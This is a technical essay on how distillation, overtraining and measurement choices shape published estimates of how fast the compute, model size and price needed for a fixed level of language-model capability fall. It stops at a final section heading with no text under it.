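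Distilled models also improve unevenly across benchmarks. Minitron 8B beat Nvidia's earlier 8-billion-parameter model by 9.1 points on MMLU but by only 2.2 on HellaSwag, and it was slightly behind on ARC-Challenge. An estimate of Minitron's gains based on exam questions such as those in MMLU-Pro may therefore be higher than one based on a wider range of tasks.

Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, is harder to judge, and Mertens and colleagues did not check for it. MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024, so later models had more opportunity to train on it, which would make progress look faster. This probably doesn't explain Minitron 4B's score, because Nvidia released the model only a month or so after the benchmark. Still, MMLU-Pro reuses many questions from the older MMLU, which had been public for years, and a teacher model trained on those questions can pass the answers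 on to its student.

### The 15 percent threshold

A rescaled score of 15 percent means answering about 23.5 percent of ten-option questions correctly, compared with 10 percent by guessing. At such low scores, even a small improvement normally requires much more compute. By the fitted slope, moving from 10 to 15 percent takes 3.9 times as much compute, while moving from 50 to 55 percent takes only 1.8 times as much. Training that merely helps a weak model handle multiple-choice questions could therefore let it reach 15 percent with much less compute.

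Mertens and colleagues chose 15 percent because a model had passed it by January 2023, which gave them a long series. Developers then had more time to reduce the compute needed for that score than for a higher one. More releases also mean more chances for an unusually efficient model to set a new minimum, even if the typical model has not improved.

All of these problems are worse for the largest number in the paper. Mertens and colleagues report that compute fell close to 8,000-fold when they included small developers, but they don't name the model at the end of that series. If the series also began with Flan-UL2, its final model used about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, enough to train a compute-optimal model with 360 million parameters on 7 billion tokens. Nearly all the models in Apple's distillation study scored close to chance on the easier MMLU, including some trained with far more compute.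 Their training text was poorly suited to the test, but better methods alone still seem unlikely to have closed such a gap. An uncounted teacher model, inherited parameters, leaked test questions or a mistaken token count would each be a more likely explanation.

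## How do distilled and overtrained models change the measured fall in the cost of a fixed capability?

The cost of a fixed capability can mean the compute needed to train a model that has it, the number of parameters the model needs, or the price of running it. Researchers' main estimates of how fast these three measures fall range from about 3-fold to 900-fold a year. Some of that spread comes from distillation and overtraining, which change the three measures by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions.

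### How each method moves each trend

Overtraining raises training compute but lowers model size and running costs. Distillation lowers all three if the teacher's compute is excluded. The table shows how large these effects can be. It compares Llama 3 8B with the 34-billion-parameter compute-optimal model that would have the same loss. It also compares Google's 400-million-parameter student with the undistilled 1-billion-parameter model it matched, assuming both trained on the same amount of text.

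| | Training compute | Parameters | Compute to run, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining (Llama 3 8B) | 5.5 times more | 4.2 times fewer | 4.2 times less |
| Distillation, student-only | 2.5 times less | 2.5 times fewer | 2.5 times less |
| Distillation, with the teacher's logits | 2.7 times more | 2.5 times fewer | 2.5 times less |

A method that lowers a cost once affects the annual rate of decline only while developers use it more each year or get more out of it. Developers have been overtraining models more. Epoch AI estimated that tokens per parameter grew 3.1-fold per year in open models. At that rate, the ratio would take about 2.7 years to rise from the Chinchilla level to the recent level, which is about 20 times as high.

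The penalty formula for overtraining, with $\eta = 0.178$, implies that a model at 20 times the optimal ratio needs 2.1 times the training compute for the same loss, but only a third of the parameters. If overtraining grew to that level over 2.7 years, the training compute for a fixed loss would rise about 1.3-fold a year and the parameters would fall about 1.5-fold a year. If the models in a study followed this average rate, a measured 3-fold yearly fall in training compute would understate an underlying improvement of about 4-fold.

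### Training compute: 3-fold, 6-fold or 60-fold a year

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published rates, including the halving time of 8.4 months from Ho's 2024 study, or 2.7-fold a year (95 percent range 1.8 to 6.3). Ho's study covers only pre-training, so it misses whatever small models gain in post-training from a stronger model's answers. Its data also end in 2023, before most of the distilled models discussed here came out.

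Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend, because models soon reach its ceiling, so the team put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They then related capability to training compute $F_m$:

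$$C_m = k \ln F_m + q_m.$$

The slope $k$ shows how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The remainder $q_m$ measures how good the methods are. If $q$ rises by $\Delta q$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta q/k}$.

The team estimated $k$ within three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year. Together, these values give a roughly 6-fold fall each year. The full range is 1- to 50-fold, largely because $k$ was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1.

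For this estimate, they dropped models known to be distilled, a choice that some researchers dispute. An appendix puts those models back, which also adds the Qwen 2.5 family to the estimate of $k$, and gives about 5-fold a year. (The rounded inputs in the appendix work out slightly higher, at 6-fold.)

That small change is weak evidence about catch-up, because the main estimate follows the most capable models, and a student seldom sets a capability record. A second series, which Ho and colleagues built from the models with the highest $q$ at each date regardless of capability, is a better test. Distilled models should stand out there, because a student gets a high $q$ when its teacher's compute isn't counted. Yet including distilled models raised the estimate only from 8-fold to 9-fold with the slope from the first Llama family, and the estimate stayed at 4-fold with Llama 2's slope and 30-fold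 with Llama 3.1's.

This is weak evidence that distillation hardly matters, because without disclosure from developers the team often couldn't tell which models were distilled. They note that OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5, and that many recent models probably trained on synthetic data. The sample classified as undistilled therefore probably includes many distilled models.

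Overtraining affects the estimate through $k$. Meta trained the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on almost the same number of tokens, so the small one is far more overtrained. According to the refitted loss law, $k$ should be about 40 percent higher for this pair than for compute-optimal models. If all three families had the same bias, correcting $k$ alone would raise the estimate from 6-fold to about 12-fold.

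But Llama 3.1 had the lowest $k$ of the three. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain this, since to their knowledge Meta did not distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. But Meta did use the 405-billion-parameter model to improve them in post-training. If the sample contains scores for the instruction-following versions, that improvement would narrow the gap between small and large models and lower $k$, which makes progress look faster.

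MIRI's technical governance team published the fastest of these estimates in December 2025. Its catch-up analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each score level, the analysis selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and fits a line through them. The median fall in required compute across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement was 57-fold, which the analysis rounds to 60.

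| Estimate | Models followed | Distilled models | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Language models, 2012–2023 | Not separated | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main | Most capable at each date | Left out where known | 6-fold (1–50) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, appendix | Most capable at each date | Included | 5-fold |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct method | Least compute at each level | Not stated | Median 10-fold (2–400) |
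| MIRI | Least compute at each level | Included | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (weighted average) |

The "direct method" in the table is nearly the same as MIRI's. Ho and colleagues tried it on ten overlapping ranges of capability and judged it quite unreliable. MIRI's analyst replied that the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate is no better founded, because its slope depends on just 12 Llama models. Both criticisms are fair. After weighing the other evidence, the analyst reached an overall estimate lower than the headline figure, at about 20-fold a year with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

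As a check, MIRI's analysis compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests and took about a tenth of the training compute. That fits a rate of 60-fold a year. But the tenfold saving leaves out the compute of the Qwen models that generated some of Qwen3's training text and were distilled into its smaller models. The newer model also costs more per answer, because its price per token is similar but it writes out long reasoning first.

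### Picking the model with the least compute

A trend line through the lowest-compute model at each capability level favours models whose compute is underestimated. This can happen because a distilled student's total leaves out its teacher's compute, or because a model's reported token count is too low. A model whose compute is overestimated drops out of the line, unless it was the first to reach that level.

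Errors alone can therefore produce a falling trend. Suppose every model at some capability level took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate will on average be about 2.2 times too low among five such models and about 3.6 times too low among twenty. The measured compute therefore falls by a factor of about 1.6 as the number of models grows from five to twenty, although nothing has improved.

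Early versions of the MIRI analysis gave rates of about 200-fold a year because a couple of models, including Aya Expanse 8B, had wrong compute entries. Correcting them brought the rate down, but smaller errors are harder to spot. Using only the compute estimates that Epoch AI marks as confident gave a median rate of 13-fold a year and a weighted average of 47-fold.

The measured rate is also inflated when the first model to reach a capability level used more compute than necessary. At one level in MIRI's data, the trend line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, and a week is too short for training methods to improve tenfold. The measured rate for that level was 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues give a similar example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after its release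 with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute required would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

One critic argued that MIRI's whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both known for using a lot of compute. When the analyst reran the numbers without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is the better summary because a few extreme levels can't move it much.

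The lines for index scores of 5, 10 and 15 start with far more compute than those scores required. Each starts with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 but was the first model in the data to pass all three levels, because weaker models from before 2023 lacked either a compute estimate or a score.

Part of the gap between 3-fold and 16-fold is real, because post-training has improved greatly since 2023 and a pre-training estimate leaves that out. But the index also counts skills that developers of older models never trained for, such as using software tools, and the analysis uses reasoning models' scores at their highest effort. A model that reasons at length makes up for less training compute by using more compute when it runs, which makes training look more efficient.

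### The forecast for September 2026

MIRI's analysis ended with a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training that took an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The analyst expected some model to reach 65 within a year using about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 20 times less, with an 80 percent range from $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$. The critic disagreed with the analyst about the method but gave a similar estimate of $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with a range from $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$.

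The forecast remains unresolved, although its date has passed. A score of 65 no longer means the same thing because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, and scores run lower on the newer version. Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, gets 10 on it, less than half of what GPT-4 got on the old version. A fair check would be to score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the newer version and find the model that matches it with the least training compute. That model is probably small, and developers of small models often don't publish the number of training tokens, which is needed to estimate compute.

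The Gemma models give a rough idea of the rate at a much lower capability level. Gemma 4 E2B, which came about a year after Gemma 3 27B, scored 15 compared with the older model's 10. Google hasn't disclosed how many tokens E2B trained on. If it was 14 trillion, as for Gemma 3 27B, training the student alone took $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a 12-fold fall. If it was 36 trillion, as for Qwen3-8B, the fall was under 5-fold. Both figures would be within MIRI's wide range, but they exclude the compute for any teacher and the extra compute for running E2B with reasoning.

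### Model size and the densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how many parameters a given capability needs. They trained small reference models and fitted curves that predict test scores from model size. A model's capability density is the number of parameters the reference model would need for the same score, divided by the number the model has. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

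Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. It rose from below 0.1 for the first Llama in February 2023 to about 3 for the best models of 2024. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a later version of the analysis, which covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls about 11-fold a year.

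Overtraining raises density directly, because the calculation assumes that the reference model trained on exactly one trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues credit much of the trend to more and better data, and point out that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Under the refitted loss law, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a density of 1.2. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens of the same text, it would have the loss of a 23-billion-parameter reference model and a density of 2.9. The extra text would therefore raise density 2.4-fold, while measured density rose 30-fold. Most of the trend needs another explanation, such as better text, training aimed at the five benchmarks, or distillation.

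Xiao's team compared pruned and distilled models with the larger models they came from, and concluded that compression usually doesn't improve density, possibly because developers train the small models too briefly. Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and a 4-billion-parameter Minitron made from Llama 3.1 8B were all less dense than the larger models. Only Gemma 2 9B, a distilled model that was among the densest in the first study, was denser than the model it came from.

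This doesn't show that distillation fails to reduce size, because the relevant comparison is with a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. Google's experiments show a clear gain from distillation in that comparison. Llama 3.1 8B's density is also hard to improve on, since training on 15 trillion tokens had already made it high.

The densing law probably doesn't hold for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models on factual questions and modelled their accuracy as a function of size and release date. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by under 2 points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls this a falsification of the law, but that is too strong, because the paper also acknowledges that density has grown on reasoning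 benchmarks. A better conclusion is that the number of parameters needed for a fixed capability has fallen quickly for reasoning and hardly at all for recall.

One would expect this pattern if distillation drove the trend, because students learn reasoning from a teacher more easily than they learn rare facts. One would also expect it if a network's size limits how many facts it can store, with or without a teacher.

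### Prices

Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for models that matched earlier record scores on six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the record. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came in the last year of that period, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will continue.

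Price per token is a poor measure of what a capability costs when newer models use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues instead calculated the price of running a whole benchmark, by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. In their data, which cover April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. These rates are for models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

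Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate technical progress by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Those prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. Hardware gets about 30 percent cheaper each year for the same performance, and removing that effect leaves a 3.2-fold annual fall, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 6.8. They call this algorithmic progress, but explain in a footnote that the term can include better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation. It would also include overtraining, which makes models cheaper to run.

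This estimate also tracks the best models available. When the team included every open model in the sample, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from hardware improvements alone. The 3.2-fold rate therefore describes the best deal on the market, which is what buyers care about, but is a weaker guide to typical models.

Prices also fell faster for higher scores. They fell 31-fold a year in the top range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The researchers suggest that greater use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs could be the reason. A simpler possible explanation is that a company that has just set a record can charge a high price until competitors catch up. Over the same period, the price of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

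| Price measured | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, at an earlier record score (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Per benchmark run, all developers (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Same, open-weight models, hardware removed | 2024–2025 | About 3-fold |

The measured fall in price depends on what a study holds fixed. Xiao and colleagues found that the cheapest model better than GPT-3.5 cost 20 dollars per million tokens in December 2022 and 7.5 cents in August 2024, a fall of about 29-fold a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by market tier instead of ability. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, so they fell less than 2-fold a year. Models within a tier keep improving, so buyers receive much of the progress as higher quality instead of lower prices.

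Tadepalli attributes the very large falls in raw prices partly to hardware and pricing, and partly to distillation and overtraining, through which developers use more training compute to reduce running compute. According to an estimate quoted in the same paper, using ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut running compute about tenfold. Overtraining alone can't achieve that if the refitted loss law is right, because under that law overtraining can make a compute-optimal model at most about seven times smaller.

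Tadepalli is also somewhat reassured that the 3.2-fold rate for running costs is close to the 2.7-fold rate for training, and combines both with two others into one estimate of about 2.5-fold a year. The agreement is weaker support than it looks and may be a coincidence. Growing overtraining pushes the two rates in opposite directions, and the running-cost estimate includes distillation, which the training estimate mostly can't because it relies on pre-training data up to 2023.

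### Can distillation lower costs every year?

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, proposed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation mainly explains the 3-fold yearly fall in running costs. The largest models keep improving, partly because companies spend more on them. Each new one is a better teacher, so the small models distilled from it reach scores that used to require a bigger model. Running costs at a fixed score can therefore keep falling even if nobody invents a better way to train or distil.

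In a hypothetical example, a company trains a new flagship model each year with ten times the compute of the last one and no new methods, and the flagship's score rises by 5 points. The distillation recipe never changes. A student with 20 billion parameters always scores 10 points below its teacher, and each halving of the student's size lowers its score by another 5 points. Every student trains on 10 trillion tokens.

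| Year | Teacher's training compute (FLOP) | Teacher's score | Smallest student that scores 50 | Student-only compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 60 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 65 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 10²⁷ | 70 | 5 billion | 3 × 10²³ |

The size, running costs and student-only training compute of a model that scores 50 all halve every year, so all three measures would show steady progress. But the total compute used to produce each new student, including its teacher's, rises almost tenfold a year.

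A reader of Byrnes's post objected that distillation is a one-time gain. The reader argued that small models jump ahead when developers first use distillation, but that afterward the gap between Google's small Gemini Flash and its large Gemini Pro stays roughly the same from one generation to the next. On this view, distillation adds further gains only if the method itself improves, which would be ordinary algorithmic progress.

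Byrnes replied that if the student's size is fixed at, say, 50 billion parameters, distilling from a newer, stronger flagship should produce a better model than distilling from an older one. A developer can then use that improvement to make a smaller model that is still as good as last year's. The reader accepted that this could produce a continuing fall in cost, but thought most of it should count as an improvement in data.

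In the invented example, the reader is right that distillation gets no better, since the 20-billion-parameter student stays exactly 10 points behind its teacher. The cost of scoring 50 still halves each year because the teacher improves. The reader's argument is about the gap between two models at one date, while the published trends measure the cost of one score at different dates.

Byrnes's argument depends on better teachers continuing to produce better students. The Apple experiments give some reason to doubt this. They showed a capacity gap, in which too strong a teacher produced a worse student, so a fixed recipe could stop working as flagship models improve. Other results support Byrnes's argument. Google found that a larger teacher became the better choice when the student trained for longer, and Goyal's team got its best students from a teacher that had learned to reason through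 reinforcement learning. Developers can also distil in steps, through a model of intermediate size.

Showing that distillation works does not show that it is the *main* cause, because small models have also improved without teacher models. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data and training recipes alone cut the compute needed for a given score 15-fold over six years, or about 1.6-fold a year.

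### How much of the trend is distillation?

The available data can't show how much of the fall in training compute comes from distillation. Adding the known student models to the *Rosetta Stone* data changed almost nothing, but the data probably already contained other students. MIRI's higher rates include the effects of student models, post-training, reasoning, benchmark-focused training and errors in the compute estimates. A single student can account for a whole trend. The 50-fold fall that ends with Minitron 4B disappears if the model's training compute includes the compute for the logits and a sixth of the teacher's training.

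A rough calculation is possible for running costs, because some of the other causes have been estimated separately. Growing overtraining would cut the parameters needed for a fixed loss by about 1.5-fold a year. Patel and Han's 1.6-fold yearly gain in training compute corresponds to about 1.25-fold in model size, since the size of a compute-optimal model grows roughly with the square root of compute. Dividing the 3.2-fold fall in running costs by both factors leaves a 1.7-fold fall that these two causes don't account for.

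| Cause | Yearly fall in running cost |
|---|---|
| Growing overtraining | 1.5-fold |
| Better data and recipes, without a teacher | 1.25-fold |
| Everything else, including distillation | 1.7-fold |
| All causes, after removing hardware | 3.2-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, "everything else" is a little under half of the total. It includes distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, better post-training and more efficient serving software. On these central figures, distillation is probably a substantial cause of the fall in running costs but not the main one.

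The calculation is rough because it mixes loss with test scores and because Patel and Han's models were tiny. The 90 percent range for the total alone means the remainder could be anywhere from no gain to 3.6-fold a year. Distillation might therefore contribute nothing, or the remainder might be large enough for Byrnes to be right that distillation is the main cause.

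## Should these gains count as algorithmic progress?

Distillation should count as algorithmic progress if we are measuring how much compute others need to match an existing capability. If we are measuring how far better methods can push the best models, only the gain that remains after including the teacher's compute should count. Overtraining should be treated separately because it raises training compute and saves compute only when people use the model.

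### The argument for counting distillation

Hernandez and Brown defined algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a past capability. Distillation counts under that definition because it lets a developer reach such a capability with less compute, and later developers usually have earlier models to distill.

MIRI's analyst used this argument to call the exclusion of distilled models "unprincipled". Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones and to help with research and engineering, so the analyst saw no reason to single out distillation. The analyst allowed for exceptions, citing a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. The premise that developers have a teacher therefore depends partly on whether other companies let them use their models.

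Comparing distillation with ordinary research strengthens the argument. Finding a better optimiser takes many experiments, and nobody adds the compute from those experiments to every later training run that uses the optimiser. It isn't obvious why a teacher model's compute should be treated differently.

### The argument against

An optimiser can keep working as budgets grow, even on a run ten times larger than any before. Distillation helps a student mainly with what its teacher can already do, so going well beyond the teacher usually requires a stronger one, which takes more compute to train.

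Opponents of counting these gains point out that the developer of the largest model has no larger teacher to distill from. They argue that if algorithmic progress means getting more capability from a given amount of compute, distillation has only shifted some of the compute from the small model's total to the teacher's.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main *Rosetta Stone* estimate for a narrower reason. They wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, especially for the best models. A small student with a strong teacher scores well for its recorded compute, so including it flattens the slope between compute and capability and makes progress look faster.

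It is therefore sound to leave student models out of the slope, whatever one thinks of distillation. A catch-up trend should include them, because a developer who wants to match an existing model can use a teacher model. The two sides disagree mostly because they are measuring different things.

### Is it really data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to the word "algorithmic". He argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that data accounts for much of the progress they call algorithmic. Developers once trained models on almost uncurated web pages and now use text that closely targets the skills they test. Millidge compares this to tutoring a child for one particular exam, which raises the score without changing the child's aptitude.

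Millidge's main example is that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. But Qwen3-8B took about twenty times the training compute of Llama 2 7B, so better data can't explain the whole difference. He also cites spending on human-made data, with the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earning around a billion dollars in revenue. He admits that he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence.

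He did propose a test, which was to train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran a similar test and found that newer data helped more than newer training recipes. The two kinds of improvement were also largely independent. Adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

This supports Millidge's view that data is important, but it provides little evidence about distillation. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same collection of web pages and contained no synthetic text, which Millidge thinks produced much of the recent gain. Patel and Han also caution that model research did more than save compute. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and memory use manageable, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

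In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds Millidge's case persuasive and considers synthetic data and distillation its strongest part. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At Ho's best guess of 10-fold progress a year, it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. But he has a reservation, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

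One reader of Byrnes's post on algorithmic progress objected that synthetic data should be classed with algorithms, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from games it played against itself, and few people would credit its success to better data. The objection is fair, and it shows that whether a gain is labeled data or algorithms matters less than what limits further gains. Filtering can only draw on a finite supply of web pages, expert-written examples cost money, and text from a teacher model is only as good as the model and the checks on its answers.

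### New methods and better teachers

A student model can need less compute because somebody invented distillation, improved it, or trained a better teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) traces distillation to a 2006 paper on compressing models, so gains since 2023 must come from wider use, better recipes or better teachers.

Let $C(r,T)$ be the compute of the student's own run when it reaches a fixed score with recipe $r$ and teacher $T$. If both change between two dates, the measured saving splits into two factors:

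$$\frac{C(r_0,T_0)}{C(r_1,T_1)} = \frac{C(r_0,T_0)}{C(r_1,T_0)} \times \frac{C(r_1,T_0)}{C(r_1,T_1)}.$$

The first factor compares two recipes with the same teacher, and improvements in it are algorithmic progress by any definition. It includes gains from on-policy distillation and from learning how much weight to give the teacher. Lu and Liu found that this weight should be low for weak teachers and higher for strong ones.

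The second factor compares two teachers with the same recipe. In the last section's invented example, where the flagship improved each year and the student shrank by half, the first factor is 1 and the second is 2, so all of the saving came from the extra compute used to train the flagship.

A teacher may be better because of better methods instead of more compute. In that case the student's gain reflects real progress, but that progress happened in the teacher's training. A forecaster who adds the student's compute savings to the teacher's will count the same improvement twice.

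### Overtraining moves the bill

Overtraining is what economists would call a movement along a curve, rather than a shift of the curve. A developer uses more training compute to get a smaller model, and anyone with enough text could have made the same choice years earlier. Judged by training compute alone, overtraining is a step backwards. Under the refitted loss law, Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much compute as the compute-optimal model with the same loss, which is a compute multiplier of about 0.18.

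Overtraining can be a clear improvement when judged by lifetime compute. If people run 50 trillion tokens through Llama 3 8B, training and use together take $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The matching 34-billion-parameter model would take $3.5 \times 10^{24}$, or 2.3 times as much. But overtraining is still not a new method. The progress is in learning how to choose the best model size for an expected demand, as Sardana's team did, just as the Chinchilla rule was progress in choosing a size for a training budget. Techniques that make overtrained models easier to fine-tune or compress would also count, because they improve the performance achievable with a given amount of compute.

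Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and use less clear, because the model has to write huge numbers of answers during training. A smaller model writes them with less compute. Patel and Han give this as one reason developers overtrain frontier models, by up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Suppose the developer generates each reinforcement-learning token once, at $2N$ FLOP, and trains on it once, at $6N$ FLOP. Llama 3 8B would then break even with the 34-billion-parameter model after about 2.9 trillion such tokens, compared with 11.4 trillion tokens in ordinary use. Beyond 2.9 trillion tokens, overtraining reduces total training compute as well, if both models learn equally well from the same number of tokens.

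### Flagship models as students

Llama 4 is evidence against the claim that frontier developers have no larger teacher. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that Maverick, the company's main general-purpose model at the time, was distilled from the unreleased Behemoth. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token and Behemoth uses 288 billion. Meta reports that the distillation substantially improved Maverick's quality.

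Because Meta trained Behemoth and Maverick together, it had to run Behemoth separately only on new data. Running Behemoth on that data takes about 5.6 times as much compute per token as training Maverick on it. According to *Llama 4*, a page of one researcher's notes, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. If so, Behemoth, the largest run, contributed to the product line only as a teacher.

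This example contradicts the premise as people usually state it, because a frontier developer can train a larger teacher for its own flagship. The more careful claim, that somebody has to train the largest model without a larger teacher, still holds. That training run belongs in any count of what it took to produce Maverick's capabilities. The best model a company sells may not be the best measure of what the company can achieve with its compute.

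DeepSeek's latest flagship is a harder case for those who don't count these gains as algorithmic progress, because its teachers were no larger than the student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert learned first from good examples in its area, then through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then merged their skills into a single model by on-policy distillation.

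Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds similar recipes at several other companies. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Reinforcement learning in one area tends to damage skills in another, and training separate specialists avoids this. The teachers and the student are usually versions of the same base model.

Here distillation is a stage in training a frontier model. The developer pays for the experts, so their compute belongs in the total. If the merged model is better than one trained with reinforcement learning in all areas using the same total compute, the method counts as frontier progress. The published descriptions don't include that comparison, but the wide adoption of the recipe suggests that developers expect the merged model to be better.

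### Students that outdo their teachers

Lu and Liu tested whether a teacher has to be stronger than its student. They trained 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher, they tried six weightings of the teacher's probabilities against the actual next token and reported the best result.

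A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by a relative 1.5 percent. Perplexity improved by 1.0 percent on text like the training data and by 3.5 percent on other kinds of text. The weakest teachers made some results worse. For example, one with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, worsened both perplexity measures but raised benchmark accuracy by 1.3 percent. That gain may be due to chance, because benchmark accuracy was the noisiest of the three measures and the team picked the best of six settings.

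These students gained something the teacher didn't have, so distillation doesn't always just transfer a larger model's abilities. But the gains disappear once all the compute is counted. Training the equal-sized teacher and running it over the student's text brings the total to 2.3 times the student's own compute. The team's ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens with slightly less compute than that total, improved by about 4.5 percent in accuracy, 8 percent on familiar text and 11 percent on other text.

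The result looks better for a developer who already has last year's model. In one test, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher taught an 8-billion-parameter student, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The student improved by 4.8 percent on unfamiliar text and 1.8 percent on benchmarks, but got 0.6 percent worse on familiar text. Running the teacher adds only 16 percent to the student's compute. The team's ordinary runs suggest that using that compute to train on more text would improve the score on unfamiliar text by about 2 percent. A frontier developer's smaller models could therefore be worth using as teachers, even if it has no larger one.

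In self-distillation, the teacher has the same size and design as the student and learns from the same data. Kim and colleagues got a better model this way, using text that the teacher wrote. One explanation is that two training runs pick up different patterns in the same data, and the student ends up with both, much like an ensemble of two models.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) offers some evidence for this. If a self-distilled model works like a small ensemble, averaging many of them should do no better than averaging many ordinary models. The estimated limit was a loss of 3.32 in both cases. Paraphrasing the training text lowered the limit by at least 0.12, so synthetic text can provide gains that an ensemble doesn't.

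The objection that the compute came from a larger model doesn't apply to self-distillation. But self-distillation uses extra compute to get more out of the same text, and a compute-based measure handles that badly. The best student in Kim's experiments beat the estimated limit of ordinary training on the same text, so its compute multiplier would be infinite. Tokens are the better unit in such cases, and the team's best combination of methods needed about a fifth as much text as the standard recipe. That saving will matter more if compute for pre-training grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3 percent, as the team assumes.

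In distillation, the teacher can be the same model as the student, with only a better prompt. Hugging Face reports that Cursor gave its coding model, Composer 2.5, a hint about how to behave, then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the hint. A study that excluded every "distilled" model would exclude this one too, even though its distillation involves no outside compute.

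### Do the gains add up over the years?

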